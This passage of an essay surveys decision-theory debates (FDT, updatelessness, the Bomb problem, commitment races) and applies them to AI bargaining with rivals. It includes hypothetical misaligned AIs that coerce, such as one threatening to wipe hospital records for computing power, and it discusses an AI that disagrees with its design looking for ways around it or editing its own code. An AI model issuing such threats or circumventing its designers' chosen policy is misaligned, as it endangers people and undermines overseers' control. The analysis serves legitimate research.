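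In Schwarz's example Procreation, following FDT leads to a loss that can't be excused as rare. A man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a son who followed CDT would have none and be happy.

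The son exists because of his father's decision, and a CDT agent with the same father would also exist, without the misery. A defender of FDT can still say that the son has to be miserable in order to exist, just as the traveller has to pay $1,000 to be rescued. FDT treats father and son as running the same function, and its answer here depends entirely on whether that description is right.

### Whether FDT gives definite answers

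Suppose FDT outputs Left in Bomb. To evaluate Right, the agent has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for doing this, but they think the difficulty is technical. Their reason is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

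Schwarz doubts that this helps. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT's output is Left, an agent that supposes it is Right could derive that the predictor planted a bomb, that she didn't, and that the box contains a round square. An agent that blocks these inferences no longer has consistent probabilities. It also has to decide what else to hold fixed, such as whether FDT would still give the same answer in Newcomb's problem if it gave a different one in Bomb.

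MacAskill also objects that there may be no definite answer to whether two physical things run the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same thing if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different things if it means what it does here. Armstrong replies that the machines match once you relabel their outputs, and that such a match is enough for predicting choices. But MacAskill worries that under a loose standard, matches would be everywhere. If some process in the American economy happened to match the agent's function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of box.

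Many predictors don't run the agent's function. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. An FDT agent then takes both boxes, because its decision has no influence on its nationality. MacAskill thinks this undermines the original motive for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* calls the result correct. By the same reasoning, if the predictor in Bomb had planted the bomb because the agent was Scottish and Scots usually take Right, an FDT agent would take Right and pay the $100.

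A predictor could use many methods between a full simulation and a guess from nationality, and at some point in that range FDT's answer must change. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could matter so much. Demski and Vaniver answer that every theory has such points. A traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels will also switch at some point because of a one-cent change in price.

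Demski agrees that nobody knows how to define FDT's suppositions in general, and calls the difficulty grave. He first argued that CDT faces it too, because physics is ultimately mathematics, but later withdrew that argument. He maintains that Bomb doesn't depend on resolving the difficulty. One can draw the problem as a single-player game tree, with the predictor's accuracy as a chance event, and choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree, which is to take Left. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards, including when the agent sees the bomb. Comparing these two standards doesn't require supposing that false arithmetic is true. The objection is much more serious when an AI meets a rival that only partly resembles it, because nobody can draw the tree without first deciding how far the rival's behaviour depends on the AI's policy.

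### "Not even wrong"

On 29 June 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks CDT is probably correct, renewed the dispute with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The "not even wrong" charge is that FDT has no real content. Suppose two successive versions of an AI model, or two brothers, make similar decisions by slightly different methods. If one method had given a different answer, would the other have done so too? Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter, and that FDT therefore gives no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

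FDT could be repaired by using evidence instead, asking what the agent would expect about others if it learned that its own function gave a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only for a gene that most two-boxers have. Learning that its function one-boxes would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing, though the choice has no effect on the gene. FDT's supporters reject EDT because it treats signs as effects in this way. They could count only evidence about other algorithms, but the problem would return if the predictor used a simple algorithm to check for the gene.

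"Also wrong" refers to Bomb and to a new case, in which a predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep. She wakes a person only if she predicts, with 99.9% accuracy, that thirty years later they will painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. Bentham's Bulldog says that an FDT agent who wakes up will eventually cut off its leg, and that this is crazy because the agent is already awake.

Demski's gambler example doesn't help here, because the agent loses its leg in the normal case, not through bad luck. But the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking up in place of the ride and a leg in place of the $1,000. The larger loss and the thirty-year delay make following through seem absurd, but the policy is still worth having for anyone who would rather live without a leg than never wake. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that such dispositions can be beneficial, but holds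 that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not how to program an AI.

The essay's two charges don't fit together perfectly. A theory with no content can't imply that anyone should burn to death, so the second charge applies only to versions of FDT definite enough to give an answer, such as Demski's game tree. Bentham's Bulldog also counts the lack of expert support against FDT, and believes that no academic decision theorist accepts it. An earlier version of the essay made an exception for Ben Levinstein, co-author of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but according to a correction, he doesn't accept it either.

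*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply posted soon afterwards, leaves the charge of emptiness to specialists and defends the claim that FDT agents do better. Critics can always invent a problem that rewards CDT, such as one in which a predictor pays $1,000,000 to agents who *would* two-box in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. But anyone can invent a mirror image that pays agents who would one-box. If both are equally likely, they cancel out. That leaves only "fair" problems, in which predictors respond to what agents do in the problem at hand and don't deceive them about which problem they face. The reply argues that FDT wins many of these and gives Parfit's hitchhiker as a realistic example.

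This doesn't answer the Bomb problem, which is fair in the same sense because the predictor responds only to which box the agent would take. Commenters also challenged the hitchhiker example. One argued that a strict FDT agent would refuse to pay a human driver and die in the desert, because a human driver judges the traveller's face and manner and doesn't run anything like her decision function. If so, FDT's advantage is clearest among programs that can read each other, and may disappear among people.

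### FDT as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (8 July 2026), Elias Schmied proposes a way around the argument. He suggests that defenders of FDT stop claiming that taking Left is rational. Nearly everyone agrees that it can be good to bind yourself in advance, for example to refuse a blackmailer who can predict you. Schmied generalises this into one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

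Schmied tests the idea on a revised Bomb, in which Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing a real bomb in Left, so this settles the question Dai raised about the original. The narrator has made the great commitment. He panics, works out what his past self would have chosen, reaches for Right, and finds he can't betray that earlier self, so he takes Left and burns to death. Schmied leaves open whether a real person could do this.

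The recasting gives the same recommendations as FDT without the claim that a present choice determines a past prediction. It also fits Dai's selfish person, who had made no commitment and so had no reason to take Left. People may not be able to commit themselves that firmly. As a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* noted, someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. An AI's designers might be able to build the commitment into it.

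They would still need to know what it covers. "Whatever it would have been good to have committed to" depends on what the agent is assumed to have known at the time, and Kokotajlo found that the idea of an imagined earlier self leaves this unspecified. Schmied treats specifying it as the research that commitment theory has to do. The recasting also has the problem of undefined suppositions whenever the agent must guess how a merely similar agent would have responded to its commitment.

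Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so early. He still hopes for an account of rationality on which agents should always do what is rational, without having to force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied describes commitment theory as a starting point for discussion in the introduction to his sequence of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics*. He says that the full view behind FDT makes sense only with further metaphysical claims, which he goes on to defend.

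## What the Bomb problem tells a designer about opponents who have already committed

An AI built to resist threats could end up in much the same position as the agent facing the two boxes in Bomb, although Bomb has no rival and its predictor is long dead. The AI's designers choose a policy of resisting because rivals that foresee it will usually not make threats. If the AI then meets a rival that has committed anyway, the policy requires it to accept a crash.

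### Where the two cases match

Suppose the AI plays Chicken with the same payoffs as before, including −10 for a crash. Its policy is to swerve if its rival swerves and to go straight if its rival has committed to going straight.

| | Taking Left in Bomb | Resisting in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Take Left even with a bomb in it | Go straight even if the rival has committed |
| Usual result | Left is empty and the agent saves $100 | The rival swerves and the AI gets 3 instead of 1 |
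| Sign of failure | The bomb and the predictor's note | The rival's missing steering wheel |
| Result of going through with it | Death, where Right costs $100 | −10, where swerving gets 1 |

Anyone who thinks the agent should take Right after reading the note has the same reason to think the AI should swerve after seeing that the rival's wheel is gone. If the defense of Left is that many agents never saw a bomb, the same kind of argument supports resisting, because many rivals never committed.

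Armstrong argues that the agent in front of the bomb is almost certainly a simulation, since the chance that the scene is real is about one in a trillion trillion. The argument also applies to an AI facing a committed rival, but it is much weaker because the chance that the meeting is real can be far higher. Let *u* be the share of rivals that are unresponsive, meaning that they go straight whatever the AI's policy is. Suppose each of the other rivals decides what to do by running one simulation in which the AI sees that the rival has committed. A resisting AI then sees committed rivals only in these simulations and in real meetings with unresponsive rivals, so when it sees one, the chance that the meeting is real is *u*. If it is in a simulation, going straight gains the real AI 2 points, because the rival will swerve. If the meeting is real, going straight loses 11 points. An AI that cares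 only about the real result should therefore go straight if 2(1 − *u*) is more than 11*u*, that is, if *u* is below 2/13, or about 15%.

### Nobody fixes the failure rate

An agent that compares the two policies in advance reaches the same limit of 2/13, since yielding is worth 1 and resisting is worth 3 − 13*u* on average.

MacAskill invented Bomb, so he could make its failure rate as small as he liked, and Demski's defence of Left relies on that rate being small. A designer who builds an AI to resist can't assume that crashes will be rare. When *u* is just below the limit, resisting is still the better policy even though almost one meeting in six ends in a crash.

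The limit also depends on how bad a crash would be for the AI and the people it serves. If a crash has value *c*, resisting is better only while *u* is below 2/(3 − *c*).

| Crash payoff for the AI's side | Resisting pays if *u* is below |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
| −10 | 15% |
| −100 | 1.9% |
| −1,000,000 | 2 in a million |

These payoffs are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. But they show that for an AI in charge of something precious, such as a power grid, resisting is worth the risk only if unresponsive rivals are very rare.

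Designers will also be unsure what *u* is. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 60%. The average is 16%, just above the limit for a crash payoff of −10, so yielding is slightly better even though they think resisting would probably turn out better. An AI that could learn more about *u* before fixing its policy might do better than one that always yields or always resists.

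Unlike the error rate in Bomb, *u* depends on what other agents decide, and they may be reasoning about the AI. A change in the AI's policy, or in the number of developers racing, could therefore change *u*, even if the designer's calculation treats it as a fixed probability. Demski says that UDT's standard of the best policy is clear for single-player games, which is enough for Bomb, but that it doesn't deal with games that have several players.

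Racing can raise *u* quickly. Suppose 5% of rivals would be unresponsive in any case, and the other 95% would normally study the AI before deciding. If 11% of that second group start to worry about being too late and commit without looking, *u* rises to about 15.5%, and resisting is no longer worthwhile.

A rival that could safely inspect the AI first would have no reason to commit blind. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI will yield, committing blind is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 to it. Looking first is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, because it can swerve if it finds that the AI will resist. But looking isn't safe for a rival that might discover a commitment by the AI and give in to it. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this incentive to commit early. The incentive suggests that designers who want to keep *u* low should make their AI easy to inspect and let rivals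 see that it makes no unfair demands.

The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* raises a further worry that races might push early AIs into adopting an updateless policy before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities. Such an AI could be unresponsive by accident. For instance, if it had never considered that others might resist, their policy of resisting could not have influenced its commitment.

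### Updateless agents can yield too

An updateless agent may give in to a committed rival even if it should take Left in the Bomb problem. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo said that updateless agents are cowards, like his consequentialists. He reasoned that if an agent already believed when it became updateless that a rival had committed to a demand, its best policy at that point was to give the rival what it wanted.

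The same thing can happen in Bomb. Suppose the agent sees the bomb, reads the note, and only then becomes updateless. Its prior now includes a bomb in Left, so it expects any policy of taking Left to kill it, and it takes Right. An updateless agent takes Left only if its prior dates from before it learned about the bomb.

A few months' difference in when an AI becomes updateless could determine whether it yields to a threat. Suppose that in March a misaligned AI commits itself to wiping a country's hospital records unless it gets most of the country's computing power. In June, a developer finishes an AI trained on news up to May and makes it updateless from then on. The new AI's prior includes the threat, so its value for *u* with this rival is 1. Resisting is worth −10 and yielding is worth 1, so it yields. If it had become updateless in February, it might have resisted.

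A misaligned AI can therefore beat an updateless AI as well as an updateful one if it commits before the updateless AI's prior is fixed, which may be long before the two meet. The updateless AI is safer than the updateful one only against commitments made after its prior is fixed.

The new AI might still resist if its prior treated the March commitment as dependent on its own policy. Perhaps the misaligned AI made its threat only because it foresaw that developers would build AIs that yield. But then the new AI has to work out what the misaligned AI would have done if the new AI had had a different policy, and FDT's supporters have no general method for doing that.

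### The designer's choice and the agent's choice

A designer chooses how an AI will decide before there are any boxes, while the agent in Bomb is already looking at them. This matters because, as MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the standard that makes an act right can differ from the best procedure for choosing acts. He gives the example of chess. A player wins by checkmate, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better to follow rules such as not bringing out the queen too early.

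He proposes a view called Global CDT, which applies CDT's standard to anything one can evaluate, including acts, rules, characters and whole agents. The right one of each kind is the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, under Global CDT, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Being that sort of person might benefit you because others can tell what you are like, or because they give you chances to cooperate only if you have cooperated before. Parfit would call such a person's cooperation "rationally irrational". MacAskill thinks phrases like that are misleading, because the act is just irrational and the disposition that produces it is rational.

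Suppose designers build an AI before the predictor in Bomb examines it, and the predictor bases her forecast on what the AI would do on seeing a bomb. Building it to take Left causes her to leave Left empty, except when she makes one of her very rare errors. Global CDT therefore favours building an AI that takes Left, although it also says that an AI that sees the bomb acts wrongly if it takes Left. Demski makes a similar point in his comments on MacAskill's essay, and is puzzled that MacAskill accepts so much of the reasoning behind FDT but sees no sense in which FDT does better.

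The two sides can thus disagree about whether the AI's act is rational and still agree about what to build, but only if the designers choose early enough. MacAskill says that if long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope his child followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, because she would then take everything there was to take.

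By the same reasoning, designers who know that a rival has already committed should build an AI that yields to it, because nothing they build can undo the commitment and an AI that resists will crash. But a rival that expects this can win by committing before the designers start work. The designers are then in the same position as the agent looking at the bomb. To deter such a rival, they would have needed a known policy of building AIs that resist even after learning of a commitment. Moving the choice from the AI to its designers therefore helps only against rivals that are still watching what the designers do.

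MacAskill doesn't recommend programming an AI with CDT, EDT or FDT. He thinks the best procedure to code into an AI would be "far messier" than any of them and would depend on particular facts about the world and on the AI's computing power. The limits on *u* support him on the dependence on facts about the world, since which policy is better depends on facts about rivals that no decision theory supplies.

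### What they still disagree about

Whether the act is rational could matter to a designer if the AI has its own opinion about it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes people who bind themselves to take one box as turning their future selves into automatons, who carry out the plan without deciding anything. He thinks that a rational agent who learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, and can bind itself in this way, should do so. But he maintains that nobody can rationally *decide* to take only one box.

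A designer could build an automaton of this kind, with a fixed response to committed rivals that the rest of the AI can't change, or an AI that resists because it thinks resisting is right. Demski prefers a theory that recommends both the policy and the act. He argues that in many of these problems, agents using CDT or EDT would choose FDT if they could pick a decision procedure for later use, while agents using FDT would keep it.

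An AI that was built to resist but thinks resisting is a mistake has a reason to look for a way to avoid it as soon as it sees a committed rival. If the AI can edit its own code, the rival may doubt that it will resist. Locking in the response would make it more credible, but would also prevent the AI from correcting it if the designers had misjudged the situation. An AI that approves of resisting has less need for a lock, but people who agree with MacAskill would say that its designers had taught it something false about rationality.

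Philosophers also disagree about whether such dispositions benefit the agents who have them. Like the case in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* that rewards CDT, Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge favours agents who would take *two* boxes in the original problem. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would do so. The transparent box still holds $1,000, so everyone should take both boxes here. An agent disposed to take two in the original problem gets $1,001,000, while an agent disposed to take one gets $1,000. If the predictors never err, the one-boxing disposition is better only if the original problem is at least about as likely as the revenge. Schwarz says we can't tell which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

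A reader replied that the original problem resembles everyday life, where people constantly decide whether to trust each other, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wondered whether the reply depends on too simple a picture of what people want. Real people care about integrity, reputation and the other person, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

Such demons are probably rare in human life, but in a commitment race somebody might have a motive to act like one. A misaligned AI that wants to be surrounded by AIs that give in has a reason to attack those built to resist, even when it wants nothing from them at the time. Suppose a share *v* of rivals are punishers, which crash into any AI disposed to resist and swerve for any AI disposed to yield, while the rest are responsive. Resisting is then worth 3 − 13*v* and yielding is worth 1 + 2*v*, so resisting is better only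 if *v* is below 2/15, or about 13%. A few punishers would weaken the case for resisting about as much as the same number of unresponsive rivals.

### When the story is false

The agent in Bomb knows how the predictor works and how reliable she is, but an AI would have to learn this from somebody. Let *f* be the chance that the predictor's record or note is fake and the bomb would have been there whatever the AI's policy. If death is valued at $10 million, a policy of taking Left loses an average of *f* × $10 million through fakes, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore better only if *f* is below 1 in 100,000.

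Designers would have to see about 300,000 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that the predictor fails less than once in 100,000 times. Even then, a fraud could behave honestly throughout the test and cheat later, when the prediction mattered.

If *f* is one in a million, as in the earlier example of a fraudulent predictor, taking Left is still the better policy. But fraudulent predictors would kill about a million trillion agents for every one killed by an honest predictor's mistake.

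In MacAskill's story, nobody is left who could gain from forging the note. A real AI may have enemies, and if they learn that it takes Left, they can destroy it with a bomb and a forged note. So the policy that designers choose may raise *f* as well as *u*. A designer who estimated *f* from how often such forgeries occurred before the AI existed would probably get far too low a number.

False stories can also hurt an AI that yields, because a rival may only pretend to have committed. Let *b* be the chance that an apparent commitment is a bluff and the rival will swerve at the last moment. An updateful AI expects 4*b* − 10(1 − *b*) = 14*b* − 10 from going straight and 1 from swerving, so it goes straight only if *b* is above 11/14, or about 79%. A bluffing rival therefore wins if it can persuade the AI that the commitment has at least a 22% chance of being real. An AI that resists would have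 gone straight and got 4. Designers thus have to ask which kind of deception their AI is more likely to meet, and how much each would reduce its payoff.

### Resisting just enough

An AI can resist some of the time, rather than always or never. Yudkowsky's method of refusing unfair offers only some of the time also works in Chicken if the rival can predict how often the AI will resist but not what it will do on a particular occasion.

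Suppose the AI goes straight against a committed rival with probability *s* and otherwise swerves. The rival then faces the same calculation as when a share of drivers refuse to swerve. If a crash is worth −10 to the rival, it has no reason to commit once *s* is slightly above 1/14, or about 7%. At that *s*, the AI averages about 0.2 against an unresponsive rival, instead of the −10 it would get by always going straight. The table shows how this changes the limit on *u* when a crash is worth −10 to the AI. A rival that loses less in a crash is harder to deter, so the AI has to go straight against it more often.

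| Rival's crash payoff | How often the AI must resist | Resisting pays if *u* is below |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Just over 7% of the time | 72% |
| −1 | Just over 20% of the time | 48% |
| 2 | Just over 50% of the time | 27% |

This is a large improvement on 15%. It also makes the choice less like Bomb, since an AI that meets a committed rival will usually swerve and survive. But the designers need to know roughly what payoff the rival would get from a crash. If they think it is −10 and it is really −1, resisting 8% of the time won't deter the rival, and the AI will sometimes crash for nothing. A rival that gets more than 3 from a crash will commit whatever the AI does.

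Resisting some of the time helps much less when a crash would be catastrophic. With a crash payoff of −1,000,000 for the AI's side and −10 for the rival, the limit on *u* rises only from 2 in a million to about 28 in a million. No designer could be confident that unresponsive rivals were that rare.

For stakes like these, designers might prefer an AI that resists only when a crash would do limited harm, and otherwise yields. An enemy could then no longer use a forged note to make the AI destroy itself. But a misaligned AI that can read the rule has a reason to make bigger threats. If the designers' AI resists only when the threatened outcome is −100 or better, its rivals will threaten an outcome of −101.

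## Choosing which information may change an AI's plan

Designers who build an AI to resist committed rivals rely on an estimate of how many rivals are unresponsive. Once running, the AI will learn information that bears on this estimate, including that the rival it faces has already committed. The designers have to decide which information may change the AI's plan. If all of it may, the AI is updateful, and rivals can exploit it by committing first. A fully updateless AI lets none of it change the plan and acts on its first estimate, however wrong that turns out to be.

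### The options side by side

The table shows how these two kinds of AI and three intermediate ones would act in transparent Newcomb after seeing a full box B, in the version of Bomb where the simulation sees a bomb, and in Chicken against a rival that has already committed. It assumes that the choices that looked best from the AI's original prior were one-boxing, taking Left and resisting.

| What may change the plan | Transparent Newcomb | Bomb | Committed rival |
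|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (updateful) | Takes both boxes | Right | Swerves |
| Its own reasoning, but not observations | Takes B only | Left | Resists a commitment it sees, but swerves if it had worked out that the rival would commit |
| Information older than a set delay | Takes B only | Left | Resists until the commitment is older than the delay |
| Possibilities it had never thought of | Takes B only | Left, unless it had never thought of, say, forged notes | Resists, unless it had never thought of unresponsive rivals and now thinks it should have expected many |
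| Nothing (fully updateless) | Takes B only | Left | Resists |

Even a fully updateless AI responds to what it sees, as Demski pointed out about the sandwiches, but it never swaps its plan for one that looks better later. Soto notes that the possible designs can't all be ranked from least to most updateless, since two AIs can each ignore information that the other uses.

### Being updateless about reasoning

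Logical updatelessness extends the idea to the results of an agent's own reasoning. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi that the AI has not yet calculated, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. Before the AI calculates the digit, odd and even look equally likely, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950. The AI then finds that the digit is odd and learns that an even digit was never possible. A logically updateless AI pays anyway, while an AI that is updateless only about observations refuses.

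Few people expect to meet Omega, but Soto argues that bargaining between agents who can predict one another often has the same structure. Even without seeing its rival, an AI playing Chicken might infer that the rival will go straight, either from a rough idea of how such rivals think or just from the game's incentives. If the AI then swerves, the rival has gained by being predictable. To avoid losing this way, the AI has to keep to a plan it chose before it made that inference.

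An AI can plan for future observations more easily than for future reasoning. It can list the few things it might see in a box and choose a response to each. But listing its later conclusions would require understanding thoughts it can't yet have, so it can only choose a program for its later, more capable self to run.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an early post by Demski, takes this approach. The AI thinks briefly and chooses a policy, then feeds the results of its longer reasoning into that policy. This helps in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. If it does, and treats the prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee that and leave box B empty. If the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction, it can treat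 its choice and the prediction as linked, so it takes only box B.

The agent then has to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. Suppose an AI is about to play Chicken with the usual payoffs, and 5% of rivals are unresponsive. A sound policy of resisting is worth 2.35 on average. A blunder leads to a crash, worth −10. If the AI works out, before fixing its policy, that its rival will commit, it yields and gets 1. The chances used here are invented.

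| Time spent thinking | Chance of learning too much | Chance of a blunder otherwise | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 0% | 40% | −2.59 |
| One hour | 10% | 5% | 1.66 |
| One month | 80% | 1% | 1.25 |

An hour is the best of these, but the AI couldn't draw up such a table without already knowing a lot about the game, so it has to guess early on how long to think.

Researchers came to doubt that anyone could do much better than policy selection, which provides only partial updatelessness. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, questions whether full updatelessness is achievable.

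### Priors that lock in bad policies

Any mistakes in the AI's beliefs when it fixes its policy will stay in the policy. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows how strange the results can be. Omega tells an agent that its coin landed tails and asks for $100. It returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. An updateless agent pays each time, because its prior still gives heads a 50% chance. After 100 weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, though it has known since the first visit that the coin landed tails.

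Demski's other example is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose an AI's prior gives a 1% chance that it will find itself there and receive $1,000,000 for being the sort of agent that refuses Omega. Refusing is worth 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, while paying is worth 99% of $4,950, or about $4,900. The AI therefore refuses Omega on Earth, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World.

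Designers can't easily prevent this by leaving odd worlds out of the prior. An AI needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior includes many odd worlds. Demski argues that UDT solves problems like counterfactual mugging only if the agent's prior already fits the problem, and that real agents have to learn which problem they face.

In *Coherent Care*, a later essay defending much of the case for UDT, Demski counts the need for a prior as a real drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. Demski asks, for example, which mathematical truths the prior should include. An AI will plan badly if it starts with too few, but may already know what its rivals will demand if it starts with too many.

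### Whether an updateless agent should fear information

According to Soto's 2024 post, the designer faces a trade-off, because an AI that adapts to a rival is open to exploitation and one that refuses to adapt risks a damaging conflict.

Soto thinks an AI can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If it makes that decision using everything it has learned, its rival's commitment can still influence it, and if it decides without using what it has learned, it is being updateless after all. An AI that knew exactly which situations it would face could decide in advance when to use each piece of information. For example, it could plan to use the digit of pi if a quiz-show host asked for it and to ignore it if Omega came. But agents rarely know that much about their future.

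Soto had tried to get around the trade-off in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which he worked on with Demski and Alex Appel and which his CV lists as a 2023 technical report. Their framework used logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more computation. According to Soto, the work only made the trade-off look more fundamental. It left open what the agent should update on, so somebody has to decide that. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann instead favours being completely updateful, while a researcher who writes as Diffractor has unpublished results in which updateless policies do well in the long run, provided that not much information is harmful to learn.

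Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not involve refusing to learn. In his view, learning means reacting to new information as your past self would have wanted. An updateless agent therefore still coordinates with the versions of itself that might have learned something else, and it has no need to avoid seeing the other player's move in Chicken.

Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared. An updateless AI can safely learn that its rival has committed, but whether it lets that fact change its action still depends on its prior. Suppose two updateless AIs each start out 95% sure that the other will adapt. With the usual payoffs, the best plan for each is to go straight whatever happens. When they meet, they read each other's programs and learn that neither will adapt, but they still crash because neither plan depends on what they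 learn.

Yudkowsky's account describes well how an updateless agent handles what it learns, but it doesn't help a designer choose the prior. Soto has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences will arrive at priors that let them cooperate. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them will converge on one level of updatelessness, or that they will easily avoid commitment races.

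It is also unclear which kind of AI would survive longer. A fully updateless AI bets heavily on its prior, so it risks ruin, like a gambler who stakes everything whenever the odds are favourable. An updateful AI avoids that kind of ruin but may lose its resources to bullies. Soto thinks designers could at least watch for a young AI that is about to make a naive commitment, and teach it things they are fairly sure are safe for it to know.

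### Updating on computations only

A reader of Soto's post proposed letting an AI update on its own computations but not on its observations. Such an AI would still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that the reader expected to be common in the real world. It would do badly if Omega used digits of pi, but the reader saw no reason to expect such cases often. The advantage is that thinking clearly would never leave the AI worse off, even in a commitment race.

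This last claim is doubtful. Suppose the AI suspects that if it thinks for another hour, it will learn that its rival is going to go straight, and will then swerve. It may do better to bind itself now. The reader allowed that the AI could make useful commitments by other means, for instance by building another agent. Soto replied that the AI would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much, so they might be bad ones. The pressure to commit early would remain, but outside the AI's decision rule.

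Soto also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate computations from observations. He cited *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, in which the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts about the world. The reader couldn't see the difficulty for an AI, which has a definite channel for observations and does its calculations internally. That would be true of a program that did all its own calculations. But an AI that reads another computer's answer to a calculation, or a theorem in a textbook, has observed something that it could have computed. Designers could settle such cases with a convention, but a rival would know the convention too.

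Even if the separation works, other agents may not do the same. Soto said he would gladly give up the advantages of logical updatelessness if he were very sure that everyone else would too. He wasn't sure, because different superintelligences may start from very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs have time to converge. He did think it likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. The reader asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, and thought Soto's examples mainly showed it leading to terrible decisions. They were content to lose some value in exchange for a simpler rule.

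How much the AI would lose depends on its rivals. If it resists commitments it sees but yields to those it predicts, a rival has a reason to make itself simple enough for the AI to predict its demand before they meet. The crude agents that puzzled Dai and Yudkowsky in 2009 would still beat such an AI.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Sometimes an AI makes a bad plan because it has never considered some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. For example, someone playing a board game who has never heard of a crucial rule gives it no thought at all, rather than judging it unlikely.

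Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve, but the predictor goes straight. She had not considered until now that some predictors might go straight whatever her policy is. The authors call such a predictor "crazy", and it is an unresponsive opponent in the sense used here.

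A closed-minded Alice keeps to her old plan and goes straight. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she would have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them. If that probability is *c*, a policy of going straight was worth −10*c* and one of swerving −1, so she swerves if *c* is more than 1/10. She still counts as updateless because she doesn't treat this predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy.

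A normal predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. It would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice, but it can deliberately go straight to make her think of crazy predictors. If she then decides that *c* should have been 20%, she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. The paper shows that no rule can both protect Alice from this and always follow the plan that is best by her revised prior. It favors following the plan, because by that prior a policy of going straight gets her −2 on average and swerving gets her −1. A misaligned AI might therefore win concessions from an open-minded AI just by drawing its attention to something it had not considered.

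One suggestion was for Alice to set aside some probability in advance for possibilities she hadn't thought of. According to a reply in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, this could reduce the risk of bad commitments. But Alice would still have to decide what to do when she thought of a specific new possibility, and whether to judge her plan by her old prior or a revised one.

The proposal doesn't settle what the revised prior should be. Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who thinks of a new possibility should keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she thought rain three times as likely as snow, she should still think so after hail occurs to her. This doesn't determine how likely hail is, and critics point out that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. The proposal also leaves logical uncertainty for later work, so an AI following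 it would need another rule for the results of its own reasoning.

They add that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, because other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An AI in a commitment race would therefore be under pressure to become closed-minded early. Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way of choosing sensible partial commitments, but does not think it removes the trade-off between adapting and avoiding exploitation.

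### Changing the prior

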